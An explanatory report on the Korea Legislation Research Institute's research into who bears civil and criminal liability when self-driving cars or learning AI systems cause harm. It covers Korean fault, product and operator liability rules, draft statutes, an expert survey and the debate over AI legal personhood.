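# Korea Legislation Research Institute research on liability for harm caused by AI

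## The institute and the Korean liability rules it started from

The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) is a state-funded South Korean body that studies how laws should be written. Since 2017 it has published research on who should pay, and who can be punished, when an AI system or a self-driving car injures someone or damages property. Korea had no special liability law for AI when this work began, so the researchers examined which existing rules could apply.

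Some of those rules impose fault liability, which requires intent or negligence by the person who must pay. Others impose strict liability, where the victim does not have to prove either. Several other Korean rules fall between the two, and much of KLRI's research is about them.

### What KLRI is

According to its *Introduction*, the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) was created under the KLRI Act, which took effect on 21 December 1989, and opened on 30 July 1990, with the President of the Republic as its formal founder and the source of its first assets. In 2005 it joined the National Research Council for Economics, Humanities and Social Sciences, an umbrella body under the Prime Minister's Office for government-funded institutes in policy fields such as transport, energy and labour. KLRI therefore belongs to the executive side of the state and has no formal tie to the courts or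 the National Assembly.

Han Yeong-soo, president of the Korea Legislation Research Institute, describes it in the *President's Message* as the country's only government-funded institute specialising in legislation, and says it produces about 300 research reports a year. The institute also translates Korean statutes into English and takes on projects for ministries and public bodies when questions come up during law-making. It set up an AI Legislation Team in 2024.

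KLRI's influence on legislation is advisory. Under the Korean constitution, only the government and members of the National Assembly can introduce bills, so a KLRI proposal becomes law only if one of them adopts it. Neither the *Introduction* nor the *President's Message* says how often KLRI proposals become law. The *Introduction* lists several prizes for best institute and a 2021 commendation from the prime minister for work on regulatory reform. These are signs of good standing inside government, but they do not show that any particular proposal became law.

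### Whose opinion a KLRI publication carries

KLRI publishes work by its own staff and by outsiders. OpenDOAR (2019), an international directory of open-access archives, lists journal articles, conference papers, reports and books in KLRI's repository. Readers can therefore infer little about whose view a text expresses from its appearance on a KLRI website.

Reports by KLRI staff come closest to a position of the institute. One is Jang (2018), a study of legal issues in the age of AI, whose cover names the research fellow Jang Min-Sun as the person in charge of the research. The recommendations in such a report are still the named author's, and a colleague may reach different ones a few years later. If a ministry or private organisation commissioned the work, it may also have helped choose the question.

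KLRI also commissions research from other Korean institutes or individuals, which is one of its listed functions. The conclusions of that research are the contractor's, although KLRI decided that the question deserved study.

Articles by outside scholars in KLRI's journals are even less representative of the institute's own view. Their publication shows that the editors thought the arguments worth printing, but doesn't commit KLRI to them. The institute registered its *Journal of Legislation Research* in 2007 with the National Research Foundation, the state agency that accredits Korean academic journals. The English-language *KLRI Journal of Law and Legislation* first appeared in 2011 and gained the same status in 2021.

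The same caution applies to conference papers. On 19 October 2024, KLRI and four academic partners held a conference on AI in public and private law at Sungkyunkwan University in Seoul. Of the four people who gave papers, only Lee Yoo-bong, the head of KLRI's AI Legislation Team, worked for the institute, and Lee spoke on automated administrative decisions. According to the institute's notice, *KLRI Hosts 2nd Public and Private Law Scholars Conference* (2024), Jeong Sin-dong, a professor at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies, gave the paper on tort liability, so it would be wrong to cite that paper as KLRI's view of AI liability.

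### Fault, supervision and things in the Civil Act

The rules in this and the following sections are civil, meaning that a court orders one party to compensate another. Under criminal negligence law, the state punishes a person by fine or imprisonment for carelessness that caused a death or injury. The prosecutor must prove that carelessness beyond reasonable doubt and cannot rely on the civil rules that impose liability without fault or shift the burden of proof.

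The burden of proof is the rule on which side must prove a fact, and so loses if the fact stays unproved. It often decides a case by itself. Suppose a dog bites a passer-by and nobody can say whether its keeper held the lead properly. The keeper must compensate the victim if the law requires the keeper to prove care, but not if it requires the victim to prove carelessness. Korean statutes usually allocate the burden through their wording. The claimant must prove what the main sentence of an article requires, and the defendant must prove whatever follows the words "Provided, That".

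The starting point is Article 750 of the *Civil Act*. In the Ministry of Government Legislation's English text, anyone who intentionally or negligently causes loss or injury to another by an unlawful act must compensate for it. The article has no proviso, so the victim bears the whole burden of proof. The next articles extend liability to parties other than the person who directly did the harm, and they divide the burden of proof differently.

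| Civil Act | Who pays | What the victim proves | How the defendant escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 750, general fault liability | The person who did the harm | An unlawful act, intent or negligence, loss, and the causal link | By leaving any one of these unproved |
| Article 755, supervisors | Whoever has a legal duty to supervise a person who lacks the capacity to be liable | Harm done by that person | By proving careful supervision |
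| Article 756, employers | The employer, or a manager who supervises on the employer's behalf | Loss that an employee inflicted in the course of the work | By proving due care in appointment and supervision, or that due care would not have prevented the loss |
| Article 758, structure liability | The possessor of a man-made structure; failing that, its owner | A defect in construction or maintenance, and harm from it | Possessor: by proving due care. Owner: no such escape |
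| Article 759, animals | The animal's possessor, or whoever keeps it for the possessor | Harm done by the animal | By proving care that suited the species and nature of the animal |

Supervisors and employers are both liable for harm caused by another person, but on different terms. Under Article 755, a supervisor is liable in place of the person who did the harm, and only when that person is exempt from liability, either as a minor without enough intelligence to understand responsibility for the act (Article 753) or because of mental unsoundness (Article 754). An employee normally remains liable, and an employer who pays the victim may claim the money back from the employee.

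*Proposal on Revision of the Article 759 of the Civil Code* explains that Korean scholars call an animal keeper's liability "intermediate" because it lies between fault liability and strict liability. A careful keeper is not liable, but has to prove that they took care. The term also fits the liability of supervisors, employers and possessors of structures.

The owner of a structure can be liable even after taking due care. If a wall collapses on a pedestrian because of poor upkeep, the tenant who occupies the building is liable first. If the tenant proves that proper precautions were in place, liability passes to the owner. An owner who also occupies the building has no due-care defence either. Whoever pays may seek indemnity from the person responsible for the defect, such as a negligent builder. The victim must still prove the defect, as under product liability law.

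A few general provisions apply to all these claims. Compensation covers mental anguish as well as financial loss (Article 751). If several people caused the damage together, or several took part and it is unclear which of them caused it, each owes the victim the full amount (Article 760). The claim lapses three years after the victim learns of the damage and who caused it, or ten years after the unlawful act, whichever comes first (Article 766).

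### Defective products

The Product Liability Act, in force since 1 July 2002, makes manufacturers, including importers, liable for death, personal injury or property damage caused by defects in their products. Claimants do not have to prove negligence. The Act does not cover damage to the product itself, according to the Chambers practice guide, a reference work for lawyers. If a television catches fire, the buyer can claim under the Act for the burnt room but not for the television.

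The original Korean text, *제조물 책임법*, defines a product as a manufactured or processed movable, including one that forms part of another movable or of real estate. A lift inside an office block is therefore a product. The meaning of "movable" depends on the Civil Act's definition of a thing. Article 98 of that Act defines things as tangible objects, electricity and other natural forces that people can control, as cited in *"Animals Are Not Objects"*, an Asia Business Daily report on a proposed amendment. All of these are movables except land and anything fixed to it.

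There are three named kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect exists when a product departs from its intended design and is unsafe as a result, however careful the manufacturer was.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the danger and the manufacturer did not adopt it.
- A warning defect exists when reasonable explanations, instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided the harm and the manufacturer did not give them.

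The definition also covers any other lack of the safety that people ordinarily expect. Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. To find a design or warning defect, a court must ask what would have been reasonable, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent.

In principle, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Proving a defect can be very hard for someone with no engineering knowledge and no access to the design documents. Courts often lighten the burden of proof for this reason, according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the Korean chapter of the Chambers guide.

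The legislature wrote a lighter burden into the statute itself on 18 April 2017, in Act No. 14764. KLRI's English listing of the Act (2017) shows the new provision as Article 3-2, "Presumption of Defects, etc." It took effect in 2018. A victim who relies on it has to prove three facts:

1. The damage happened while the product was in normal use.
2. The damage came from a cause within the manufacturer's practical control.
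3. Such damage does not ordinarily happen without a defect.

The court then presumes that the product was defective when the manufacturer supplied it and that the defect caused the damage. For example, if an electric heater starts a fire, its owner might show that the heater was running as the manual directs, that the fire began inside the sealed casing, and that heaters without defects do not catch fire. The owner does not have to identify which component failed. The manufacturer must then prove that something other than a defect caused the damage.

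The presumption helps claimants less than this outline suggests. Kim and colleagues report that courts have frequently accepted manufacturers' arguments that the product was not in normal use, but rarely accept their arguments on the other two points. A claimant who cannot reconstruct how the product was running at the time may therefore lose the presumption at the first step and have to prove the defect directly.

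The 2017 amendment also introduced increased damages in Article 3(2). A manufacturer that knew of a defect and failed to take the necessary measures may have to pay up to three times the loss if someone suffered serious harm to life or body as a result. This is an exception within a strict-liability statute because it depends on what the manufacturer knew.

Article 4 contains the manufacturer's defences, including the development-risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if it could not have discovered the defect given the state of scientific or technical knowledge when it supplied the product. *The state-of-the-art defence in Product Liability* (2025) observes that the defence has not yet arisen as a direct issue in Korean litigation, so there is little case law to show how much knowledge a court would expect of a manufacturer. A victim who fails under the Product Liability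 Act can still sue under the Civil Act, but must then prove fault.

### Car accidents and operator liability

A separate statute, the Compensation for Car Accidents Act, covers road accidents. KLRI's 2009 English text uses an older title, the *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Security Act*. Article 3 requires a person who operates a car for their own purposes to compensate anyone killed or injured by its operation. Korean lawyers call this person the operator and identify them by two tests, whether they control the car's operation and whether they benefit from it.

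The operator is often not the person driving. The Act uses "driver" for someone who drives on another's behalf, such as a chauffeur, whose employer is the operator. An owner can remain the operator even after someone else has taken the car. In a 2024 case that Asia Business Daily reported, an acquaintance drove off in a parked car and had an accident, and the insurer Hyundai Marine & Fire sued the owner. The lower court dismissed the claim, finding that the owner had completely lost control and benefit. The Supreme Court overturned the ruling and sent the case back.

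The victim has to prove only that the operation of the car caused the death or injury. What the operator must prove in order to escape depends on where the victim was. If the victim was outside the car, the operator needs all of the following:

- Neither the operator nor the driver was negligent.
- The victim or some third party acted intentionally or negligently.
- The car had no structural defect and no malfunction.

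These conditions make the liability nearly strict. An operator who took every precaution is still liable if the brakes failed, because the third condition is not met. The operator is also liable for an accident in which nobody was at fault, because the second condition requires someone else to be at fault.

The rule is stricter still for passengers. The operator avoids liability only if the passenger's death or injury resulted from the passenger's own intentional act or suicide. Several courts doubted whether this was constitutional, since it makes a blameless operator pay even for someone who was riding free as a favour. The Constitutional Court of Korea upheld the provision in its *Case on the Automobile Driver's No-Fault Liability* (1998).

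Article 3 covers only death and injury. Under Article 4, claims for property damage fall under the Civil Act, which requires fault.

Insurance makes this regime workable. Article 5 requires every car owner to insure against injury to others and damage to their property, up to amounts fixed by decree. Commercial carriers and car rental firms must buy additional cover, and uninsured cars may not be driven on the road. When an operator is liable under Article 3, the victim can claim directly from the insurer under Article 10 and request medical costs in advance under Article 11. A person hit by a car therefore usually receives payment without having to prove negligence or rely on the operator's own means. Asia Business Daily reported in *Establishing Insurance System Including Mandatory Autonomous Vehicle Driving Information* that the government prepared an amendment in 2020 to adapt the Act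 to self-driving cars, but KLRI's first studies of such cars were based on the earlier text.

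## Self-driving cars: driver, operator and manufacturer, 2017 to 2019

KLRI's research on liability began with cars because companies were already testing self-driving cars on Korean roads, under traffic laws written for human drivers. In 2015 the National Assembly amended the Motor Vehicle Management Act, which governs registration and safety standards. The amendment defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can operate without manipulation by a driver or passenger, and allowed the transport minister to issue temporary permits for research cars. It contained no rule on who pays when one of these cars hits somebody. Twelve cars had permits by November 2016.

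In *A Study on Improvement of Motor Vehicle Management Act for Deployment of Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), KLRI research fellows Jo Yong-Hyuk and Jang Won-Kyu trace the assumption that vehicles have human drivers to the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which has bound Korea since July 1971. The convention requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Korea's Road Traffic Act does not expressly require the driver to be in the car, but it requires drivers to work the steering and brakes accurately and to switch off the engine when they leave their seat. A driverless car cannot meet these duties.

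Most writers on the subject classify cars on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5, defined by SAE International, an American engineering association. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the system drives without a person's help in the situations it was built for. At Level 5 the person only enters a destination. A Level 4 car may also let a person drive, so some liability proposals depend on whether the person or the system was driving at the time of the accident.

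### One payer at every level

Jo and Jang found the 2015 definition ambiguous. If it covers only driverless cars, the test permits have no lawful use, because such cars may not use public roads. If it also covers cars that drive themselves part of the time, they are hard to distinguish from ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking. Jo and Jang proposed separate terms for driverless cars and for cars with both a driver and an autonomous driving system. They did not think the SAE levels would work as legal categories, because the technology improves gradually and the boundaries between most levels are unclear.

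They also wanted to keep self-certification, under which manufacturers have vouched for the safety of their own cars since 2003. The government would add safety standards covering the handover of control between system and driver, protection against hacking, and personal data.

For compensation, however, they concluded that the law needs no separate definition of an autonomous vehicle. The operator should pay at every level of automation, as under the existing car accident compensation act. They gave two reasons:

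- Victims would find it harder to recover their losses if the payer changed with the type of car. Jo and Jang doubted that the public would accept sending someone hit by an expensive Level 5 car to its manufacturer, when someone hit by an ordinary car can claim from the operator.
- Whoever operates a self-driving car for their own purposes enjoys its benefits and should accept its risks.

If the manufacturer or a fault in the road infrastructure caused the accident, the operator would pay the victim and then seek reimbursement, or the insurers would settle between themselves. This protects the victim well, but an operator or insurer suing the manufacturer would normally have to prove a defect, and Jo and Jang proposed nothing to make that easier. Car owners could therefore bear some of the cost of defective software through their premiums. Jo and Jang's solution also leaves property damage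 under fault liability, and fault is difficult to prove when nobody was driving.

Jo and Jang treated criminal liability differently, because it depends on what a person did or failed to do. Someone in a car that its occupants cannot control is a passenger and commits no driving offence. Someone who can take control remains a driver, and is likely to be negligent after ignoring a request to take over or a malfunction they knew or should have known about. Drivers would also have a duty to learn the limits of their system. Those who met these duties and still had an accident would receive lenient treatment. They did not discuss whether the state should punish the manufacturer when a driverless car kills someone.

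Although both authors were on KLRI's staff, a notice in the report states that its contents are not the institute's official view.

### A draft act that moves liability to the manufacturer

Lee Seung-jun (2017), a criminal law professor at Chungbuk National University, proposed a separate statute on self-driving cars and drafted its 17 articles in *New attempt on the Autonomous Vehicles Act based on criminal responsibility*. KLRI's journal published the paper in December 2017, a month after the staff report. Jang Min-Sun's 2018 study also called for a special act on self-driving cars.

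Much of the draft came from Germany. In September 2016 the German transport ministry set up an ethics commission on automated and connected driving, which published 20 guidelines in June 2017. The government adopted them that August. Two concern liability directly. Guideline 10 moves responsibility for accidents from drivers to the manufacturers and operators of the systems and to those who make decisions about infrastructure, policy and law. Guideline 11 applies the principles of product liability to damage from automated driving. Several other guidelines have close counterparts in the draft.

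| German guideline | Counterpart in the draft act |
|---|---|
| Protecting people comes before any calculation of usefulness (2) | The state must make the protection of every citizen's life its first aim (Article 11) |
| Manufacturers must keep improving their systems and monitor those already in use (11) | The same duty, in almost the same words (Article 9) |
| The public has a right to clear information about the technology and its programming (12) | Manufacturers must publish their algorithms before registration (Article 9) |
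| Records must show whether the person or the system was in control (16) | Cars must have recorders, and manufacturers must investigate accidents and disclose the results to victims (Articles 5 and 10) |
| In an emergency the car must reach a safe state without human help (19) | The same requirement for types of car that the ministry specifies (Article 5) |
| Driver training should cover automated systems (20) | Drivers need training and a separate licence (Article 7) |

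Lee Seung-jun agreed with the commission's best-known rules, Guidelines 8 and 9, but put neither into an article and called instead for a national body to work on the questions they address. Guideline 8 states that a choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation and that nobody can program it in advance. Guideline 9 prohibits choosing between victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition.

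Under Article 13, the manufacturer must compensate for death, injury and property damage while the car is in autonomous mode. The ministry would decide which cars this covers, and Lee Seung-jun expected it to choose Level 4 and above. "Manufacturer" includes anyone who makes the car, makes or upgrades its driving system, or supplies a system fitted after sale. This definition avoids a dispute over whether software is a "product" under the Product Liability Act, which covers only movables. Lee Seung-jun thought software built into a car should count as a component in any case.

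A manufacturer escapes liability in four situations:

- A passenger's death or injury resulted from the passenger's own intentional act or suicide.
- The manufacturer proves that the victim or an outsider was at fault and that the car had no structural defect or malfunction.
- It proves that responsibility lies with another manufacturer or with the company that supplied traffic information to the car.
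- The operator, deliberately or through gross negligence, used the car outside the conditions it was designed for, and this caused the damage.

The second defence closely follows the wording of operator liability. Victims would gain a great deal from it, because the manufacturer would have to prove that there was no defect, and victims would not have to prove even the three facts that trigger the presumption in the Product Liability Act.

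The fourth defence leaves a gap. Suppose an owner sends a car in autonomous mode into a snowstorm, which its manual rules out, and the car hits a pedestrian. The manufacturer would not be liable, and the draft makes the operator liable only when a person is driving. The pedestrian would have to rely on a general clause that refers to the existing compensation act for anything the draft does not cover.

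When a person is driving, the operator pays, unless someone proves that the manufacturer or the information supplier was responsible. This is less favourable to victims than the existing act, under which the operator is still liable if the brakes fail.

### Compulsory insurance under the draft

Manufacturers would have to buy insurance before a car is registered, and traffic information suppliers would have to do so before they start supplying data. A car maker's insurance would last until the model leaves the register, and a system maker's until the system is scrapped. Owners of cars up to Level 3 would keep their ordinary insurance, while owners of more automated cars would buy a new kind. Lee Seung-jun justified the duty to buy this new insurance on the grounds that the operator has a role in creating the risk and enjoys the benefit. Jo and Jang would hold the operator liable for the same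 reason.

The explanation and the draft differ on who pays first. In the explanation, Lee Seung-jun preferred a single-insurer model from a British bill. Under that model, the victim claims from the operator's side, which then recovers the money from the manufacturer. Article 13 of the draft, however, gives the victim a claim against the manufacturer and does not mention this order of payment, so a legislature adopting the scheme would have to add it.

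### Punishing drivers and manufacturers

The criminal provisions follow a Korean statute on traffic accidents, which spares many insured drivers from prosecution for negligent injury. Under Article 14 of the draft, a manufacturer whose defective car or system injures or kills someone faces a fine of up to three times its annual turnover. It pays no fine if it took out the required insurance in time, unless the defect was serious or the manufacturer knew of the defect and concealed it.

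A driver who causes injury or death by breaching the duties in the draft faces up to five years' imprisonment without labour or a fine of up to 20 million won. An insured driver is again exempt, unless they act intentionally or with gross negligence, for example by ignoring a request to take over. The same rules apply to someone who chooses to drive a fully autonomous car manually.

Lee Seung-jun argued that the exemption should be harder to obtain for self-driving cars than for ordinary ones, but the draft makes it easier in one respect. The existing statute does not exempt insured drivers who cause a death, whereas the draft exempts both drivers and manufacturers even in those cases. The draft also does not define a "serious" defect, although the manufacturer's exemption depends on it.

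Lee Seung-jun argued that the ordinary principles of negligence should govern criminal liability, yet the offence for manufacturers mentions only a defect and the resulting harm. He also suggested that a manufacturer could escape punishment by proving that the defect was not serious. In doing so, the company might reveal whether a worker, a supervising executive or its chief was at fault. That would help investigators, but this defence would shift part of the burden of proof to the accused.

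Drivers could not excuse themselves merely by saying they trusted the technology. Korean criminal law recognises a principle of trust, under which people may generally rely on others to follow the rules. Lee Seung-jun accepted that most users of autonomous mode are laypeople who could not foresee an accident, but limited the principle to those who followed the rules themselves. He also thought a manufacturer is not negligent for failing to program a solution to a dilemma that even a perceptive human could not solve.

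Other penalties apply whether or not anyone is hurt:

- Hacking a driving system or taking control of a car against its occupants' will carries up to five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, and up to seven years if someone is injured or killed. Manufacturers that breach their duties face the same basic penalty.
- Altering a system without authority, or using autonomous mode despite a warning that essential equipment has failed, carries up to three years or 30 million won.
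- Failing to insure carries up to two years or 20 million won.

### Foreign models and public trust

KLRI next commissioned a survey of foreign regulation, *Trends and Prospects of Legal Issues in a Global Context* (2018), from Hwang Mungyu, a professor of police administration at Joongbu University. The survey describes American, German and British law and includes a full translation of the German guidelines. Jang Won-Kyu was one of its reviewers.

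Britain had gone furthest on compensation. The bill that interested Lee Seung-jun made the insurer pay for accidents that an insured car caused while driving itself, and made the owner pay if the car was uninsured. Jo and Jang noted in 2017 that it also gave the insurer a claim against whoever was responsible for the accident. Parliament enacted this model in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of July 2018, which Hwang describes in detail. Unlike Jo and Jang's proposal, the Act does not require the victim to establish that the operator is liable.

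Germany kept a larger role for the driver. Its 2017 amendment to the Road Traffic Act permits highly and fully automated driving, but drivers must take over when the system prompts them to or when it is obviously no longer working as intended. The car must record each change of control. Compensation for an accident during automated driving can reach 10 million euros for personal injury and 2 million for property damage.

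Hwang also reports that the head of Volvo promised the company would accept full responsibility for accidents in autonomous mode. Such a promise may reassure buyers, but it leaves victims dependent on each manufacturer's policy.

The survey's advice for Korea covers more than liability. Hwang urged the country to align its law with international developments, help revise the road traffic conventions and encourage public debate. Hwang also recommended that the state set minimum performance standards, with a procedure for showing that cars meet them on real roads, and decide how much risk the public must tolerate in return for the technology.

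Public trust had become a practical concern after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% after the accident. These figures may not hold for Koreans.

### Does liability depend on the word "autonomous"?

Lee Byeong-seok (2019), a business professor at Kyungnam University, argued that the vehicle defined in the 2015 amendment cannot exist, so a debate about liability that starts from this definition has no foundation. His article, *Some Legislative Tasks Concerning the Concept of the So-Called "Autonomous Vehicle"* (title translated from Korean), appeared in issue 56 of KLRI's journal.

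The argument begins with the Korean word for autonomy, *jayul*, which combines the characters for "self" and "law". Immanuel Kant held that a will is autonomous when it follows a moral law it has given itself. Lee Byeong-seok concluded that only humans can do this, for three reasons. A car pursues only the safety goals people have set for it, however well it drives. It has no free will and merely responds as its designers arranged. It is also not a person, whom others must treat as an end and never merely as a means. A truly autonomous car would have to be legally responsible for its own driving.

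He proposed calling the vehicle an "automatic-driving-type car" and defining it by its ability to "drive" by itself. The existing definition uses "operate", which elsewhere in the same statute refers to what a person does with a car. He warned that courts might otherwise argue over the meaning of "autonomous" for decades, as they have over "operation" in the compensation act.

That warning is relevant because operator liability depends partly on control, and a defendant might argue that an owner cannot control a car that the law calls autonomous. Whatever the law calls the car, a court would still have to look at the facts, such as who could decide when and where it went.

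The rest of the argument does not show that liability depends on the word "autonomous." The compensation act applies to the operator of a car, and a self-driving car is a car under either name. Liability under the Product Liability Act depends on whether a product was defective, and criminal negligence depends on a person's duty of care. Replacing "autonomous" with "automatic" would change none of these tests. The 2015 definition also does not grant the car legal personhood. Lee Byeong-seok acknowledged that the Motor Vehicle Management Act exists to manage cars and was not written to settle compensation.

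Under Lee Seung-jun's draft statute, who pays depends on the driving mode, so its definitions must clearly separate the modes. The boundary between them does not depend on how the car is labeled.

### The same accident under the different proposals

Suppose a Level 4 car in autonomous mode kills a pedestrian because of an undetected software fault. Jo and Jang would have the operator pay first, normally through an insurer, and recover the money from the manufacturer if the evidence allowed. Under the British act that Hwang describes, the insurer would pay and could then make a similar claim against the manufacturer. Lee Seung-jun would place the final cost on the manufacturer. His explanation, but not his draft, would let the victim's family claim from the operator first. Lee Byeong-seok's argument implies that the car itself would not be liable, but not whether its operator or its manufacturer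 would be.

The proposals therefore agree more on who should pay first than on who should bear the final cost. The amendment Korea adopted in 2020 also kept the rule that the operator's side pays first, and it let insurers claim against whoever was responsible for a defect.

Views differ more sharply on criminal liability, which was examined by Lee Seung-jun and by Jo and Jang. All three would allow the state to punish a person who ignored a request to take over, and none would treat an ordinary passenger as a negligent driver. Lee Seung-jun would require even passengers in fully autonomous cars to hold a licence, whereas Jo and Jang saw no need to apply drivers' rules to them. If the person in the car did nothing wrong, Jo and Jang name nobody else whom the state could punish for a pedestrian's death. Lee Seung-jun would fine the manufacturer if it was uninsured or if the court considered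 the software fault serious.

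## The 2018 study of AI personhood and liability

Self-driving cars were a comparatively easy case because Korea already had a statute that made a car's operator pay, but other AI systems had no such statute. Jang Min-Sun addressed this wider problem in the 2018 study, asking whether an AI system could itself be liable for harm and, if not, which existing rules should decide who pays.

### A survey of 53 experts

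The study includes an online survey that ran from 11 to 19 October 2018. With help from a learned society for AI and law founded that May, Jang invited about 150 people who had researched AI and law or worked with AI. Fifty-three replied. Of these, 22 worked at universities, 10 in courts, prosecutors' offices and other legal practice, 8 at research institutes, and 13 in government, industry and other public bodies. Forty had done research on AI, 37 of them on its legal aspects.

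Respondents saw a list of 15 legal issues and picked the three most important, in order, and then the three most urgent. Four of the issues stood out:

| Issue | First choice for importance | Top three for importance | Top three for urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for accidents caused by AI malfunctions | 13.2% | 52.8% | 54.7% |
| AI's legal personhood and responsibility | 32.1% | 41.5% | 32.1% |
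| Protection of personal data | 13.2% | 39.6% | 41.5% |
| Clearer and looser rules on using data | 15.1% | 32.1% | 52.8% |

Liability for malfunctions came first in both overall rankings, but personhood was the most common first choice for importance, chosen by 17 people compared with 7 for liability. The two options overlap because the one on personhood also mentions AI's responsibility, so someone worried about who pays for an accident could have chosen either.

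The sample is too small to support a precise ranking. Six more respondents placed liability among the three most important issues than placed personhood there, and even a random sample of 53 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. This sample was not random, and people with a strong interest in the subject were probably more likely to reply. The survey shows that many informed Koreans considered liability a pressing problem in 2018, but not what Korean lawyers in general thought, still less the public.

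Respondents also considered whether AI needed a separate legal status, in a question that mentioned the European debate on electronic persons. Twelve (22.6%) thought it did, 30 (56.6%) thought it did but that it was too early, and 11 (20.8%) saw no need. In a short article on the survey, Jang (2019) combines the first two groups and reports that about 80% saw a need, though most of them thought it premature. However, 77% of respondents, the last two groups combined, did not want the new status yet.

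The written comments do not show which reading is better. Some people in the middle group saw AI at the time as a tool and would reconsider if machines with human-like judgment appeared. Others wanted a public debate first. Opponents feared that companies would use AI personhood to escape responsibility, and thought the law could secure compensation for victims without it. On a later question about how Korea should legislate, only seven people chose a fundamental change that included legal personhood.

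### Could an AI system be a legal person?

The Civil Act gives legal personhood to living humans (Article 3) and, within the limits of their stated purposes, to legal entities such as companies and foundations (Article 34). Robots and animals are things that persons can own. A victim therefore cannot sue an AI system under present law.

Jang also argues that AI should not have the same status as a human because people act from free will to satisfy their own desires. An AI system has only the autonomy its designers built in, and it has no motive of its own for solving the problems people set for it. This argument is weaker than the one from the statute, because human personhood in Korean law does not depend on the ability to act freely. A newborn baby cannot form a plan or make a contract, yet it has rights from birth.

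A limited status like a company's is easier to imagine, because legislators created such entities to meet a social need. Jang describes a proposal by the legal scholar Lee Kyung-kyu that uses the foundation, a legal entity built around donated property. A founder would donate an AI system and the money to maintain it. Once established, a foundation follows its articles rather than its founder's wishes. If engineers programmed those articles into the system and left other decisions to it, the law might treat the AI as the foundation itself. Victims could then claim against the foundation's property, up to its value. Jang considers this a theoretical possibility and does not recommend it for current AI.

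The best-known proposal came from the European Parliament, which passed a resolution on civil law rules for robots on 16 February 2017. It asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, a long-term status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. Jang reads this as a tool for compensation, since the resolution discusses robots' responsibility and does not propose rights for them, although some people took it as a step towards citizenship for robots. Mady Delvaux, who led the Parliament's work on the text, made the same comparison with companies, which have legal personhood because it is useful and not because they deserve it.

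Most of the resolution's ideas on liability do not require electronic persons. One option was strict liability, under which the victim would have to prove only the damage and that the robot's behaviour caused it. Another was "risk management", which would place liability on whoever could best reduce the risk. As Jang explains it, the operator's share under this approach would grow with the robot's capacity to learn and the length of its training. The Parliament also proposed compulsory insurance.

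Oh Byung-cheol, a law professor whose 2018 report on robots and tort law Jang cites throughout, raised several objections to electronic persons:

- Legal personhood needs a definite beginning and end, but a robot's maker or user could choose both at will.
- A robot does not start, stop or choose its course of its own accord, so it lacks the autonomy that would justify the status.
- If a self-driving car malfunctioned and injured its owner, the owner would have to sue their own car.
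- If another driver damaged the car, the car itself would have to claim compensation.

The first objection would also rule out legal personhood for companies, since founders decide when to create a company and can usually dissolve it. A public register deals with that problem. The situation in the third objection is less absurd than it sounds, because a sole shareholder can sue their own company. But a company normally has assets to pay with. A car would have none unless somebody gave it money or insured it, and then the law could make the fund or the insurer pay without treating the car as a person.

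### A delivery robot under fault liability

If the AI cannot pay for the harm, a human or a company must. Suppose a courier company buys a delivery robot that keeps learning from its trips. After some months it learns to save time by passing close to people at corners, and it knocks down a pedestrian. Nobody programmed this behaviour or was steering the robot.

Under ordinary fault liability, the pedestrian must find somebody who was at fault. Jang, largely following Oh, considers the owner, the developer and the user, and finds none of them at fault. The owner only owned the robot. The developer may have known that the robot could malfunction one day, but could not have foreseen this accident and had tested the software before sale. The user could not control the robot's movements or recognise the danger in advance.

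Chung Jin-Myung, a law professor at Dankook University, spoke on AI and tort law at one of the study's workshops. In *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Chung (2018) argues that once a system has changed through learning, its operation no longer counts as the act of the people who wrote and installed its algorithm. The system's users do not know what precautions would prevent harm.

These arguments apply to an accident that came without warning, but they do not rule out fault liability for every accident involving AI. If customers had complained for weeks about near misses and the courier company had kept sending the robot out, it could have foreseen and prevented the injury. A developer who skipped the usual tests could also be negligent. In such cases, the pedestrian could rely on Article 750 without treating the robot's movements as a human act.

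Jang also finds difficulties with each of the Civil Act's special rules:

| Rule | How it might apply to the robot | Jang's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors (Article 755) | The company supervises the robot as a parent supervises a child | The rule presupposes a wrongful act by the one under supervision, and a robot cannot commit one |
| Employers (Article 756) | The robot is the company's employee | Owner and robot have no employment relationship, and most owners would escape by proving due care |
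| Animals (Article 759) | The robot is unpredictable, like a dog | The company may not control a robot as a keeper controls an animal |
| Possessors of structures (Article 758) | The robot is a man-made object in the company's possession | The rule suits limited AI, but for more advanced AI a court could not say what level of danger is normal |

### Product liability

The pedestrian might instead sue the manufacturer. According to Jang, most Korean scholars think software alone is not a product under the Product Liability Act, but a robot with software inside it is one. The pedestrian must still prove a defect, and Jang doubts that any of the three named kinds would fit:

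- A manufacturing defect is hard to find, because the factory built this robot as planned and its behaviour changed later.
- A design defect is no easier to establish. Alternative designs may exist, but the designer cannot foresee which element will cause harm, and even the best current methods leave some errors.
- A warning defect does not fit either, because the manufacturer could not warn of behaviour that it did not foresee.

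Causation is also an obstacle, because the system is so complex that the pedestrian may be unable to tell whether the robot or the way somebody used it caused the accident. Jang concludes that the current Act does not suit AI and needs to be changed, but does not draft an amendment.

The reasoning on warning defects depends on the assumption that the algorithm in the manufacturer's AI system had no defect. This is questionable because the court often has to decide whether it had one. The assumption also conflicts with the discussion of negligence a few pages earlier, where Jang describes algorithms as inherently imperfect.

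A manufacturer that sells a learning robot knows that its behaviour will change, even if it cannot predict how. The pedestrian could argue that a reasonable design would have set a minimum distance from people that learning could not alter, or that the manufacturer would have tested new behaviour before the robot used it on the street. The manufacturer could also have told buyers to check for changes. The Act's general category of defect, a lack of the safety that people ordinarily expect, might also cover the robot. Jang quotes that category but applies only the three named kinds to AI.

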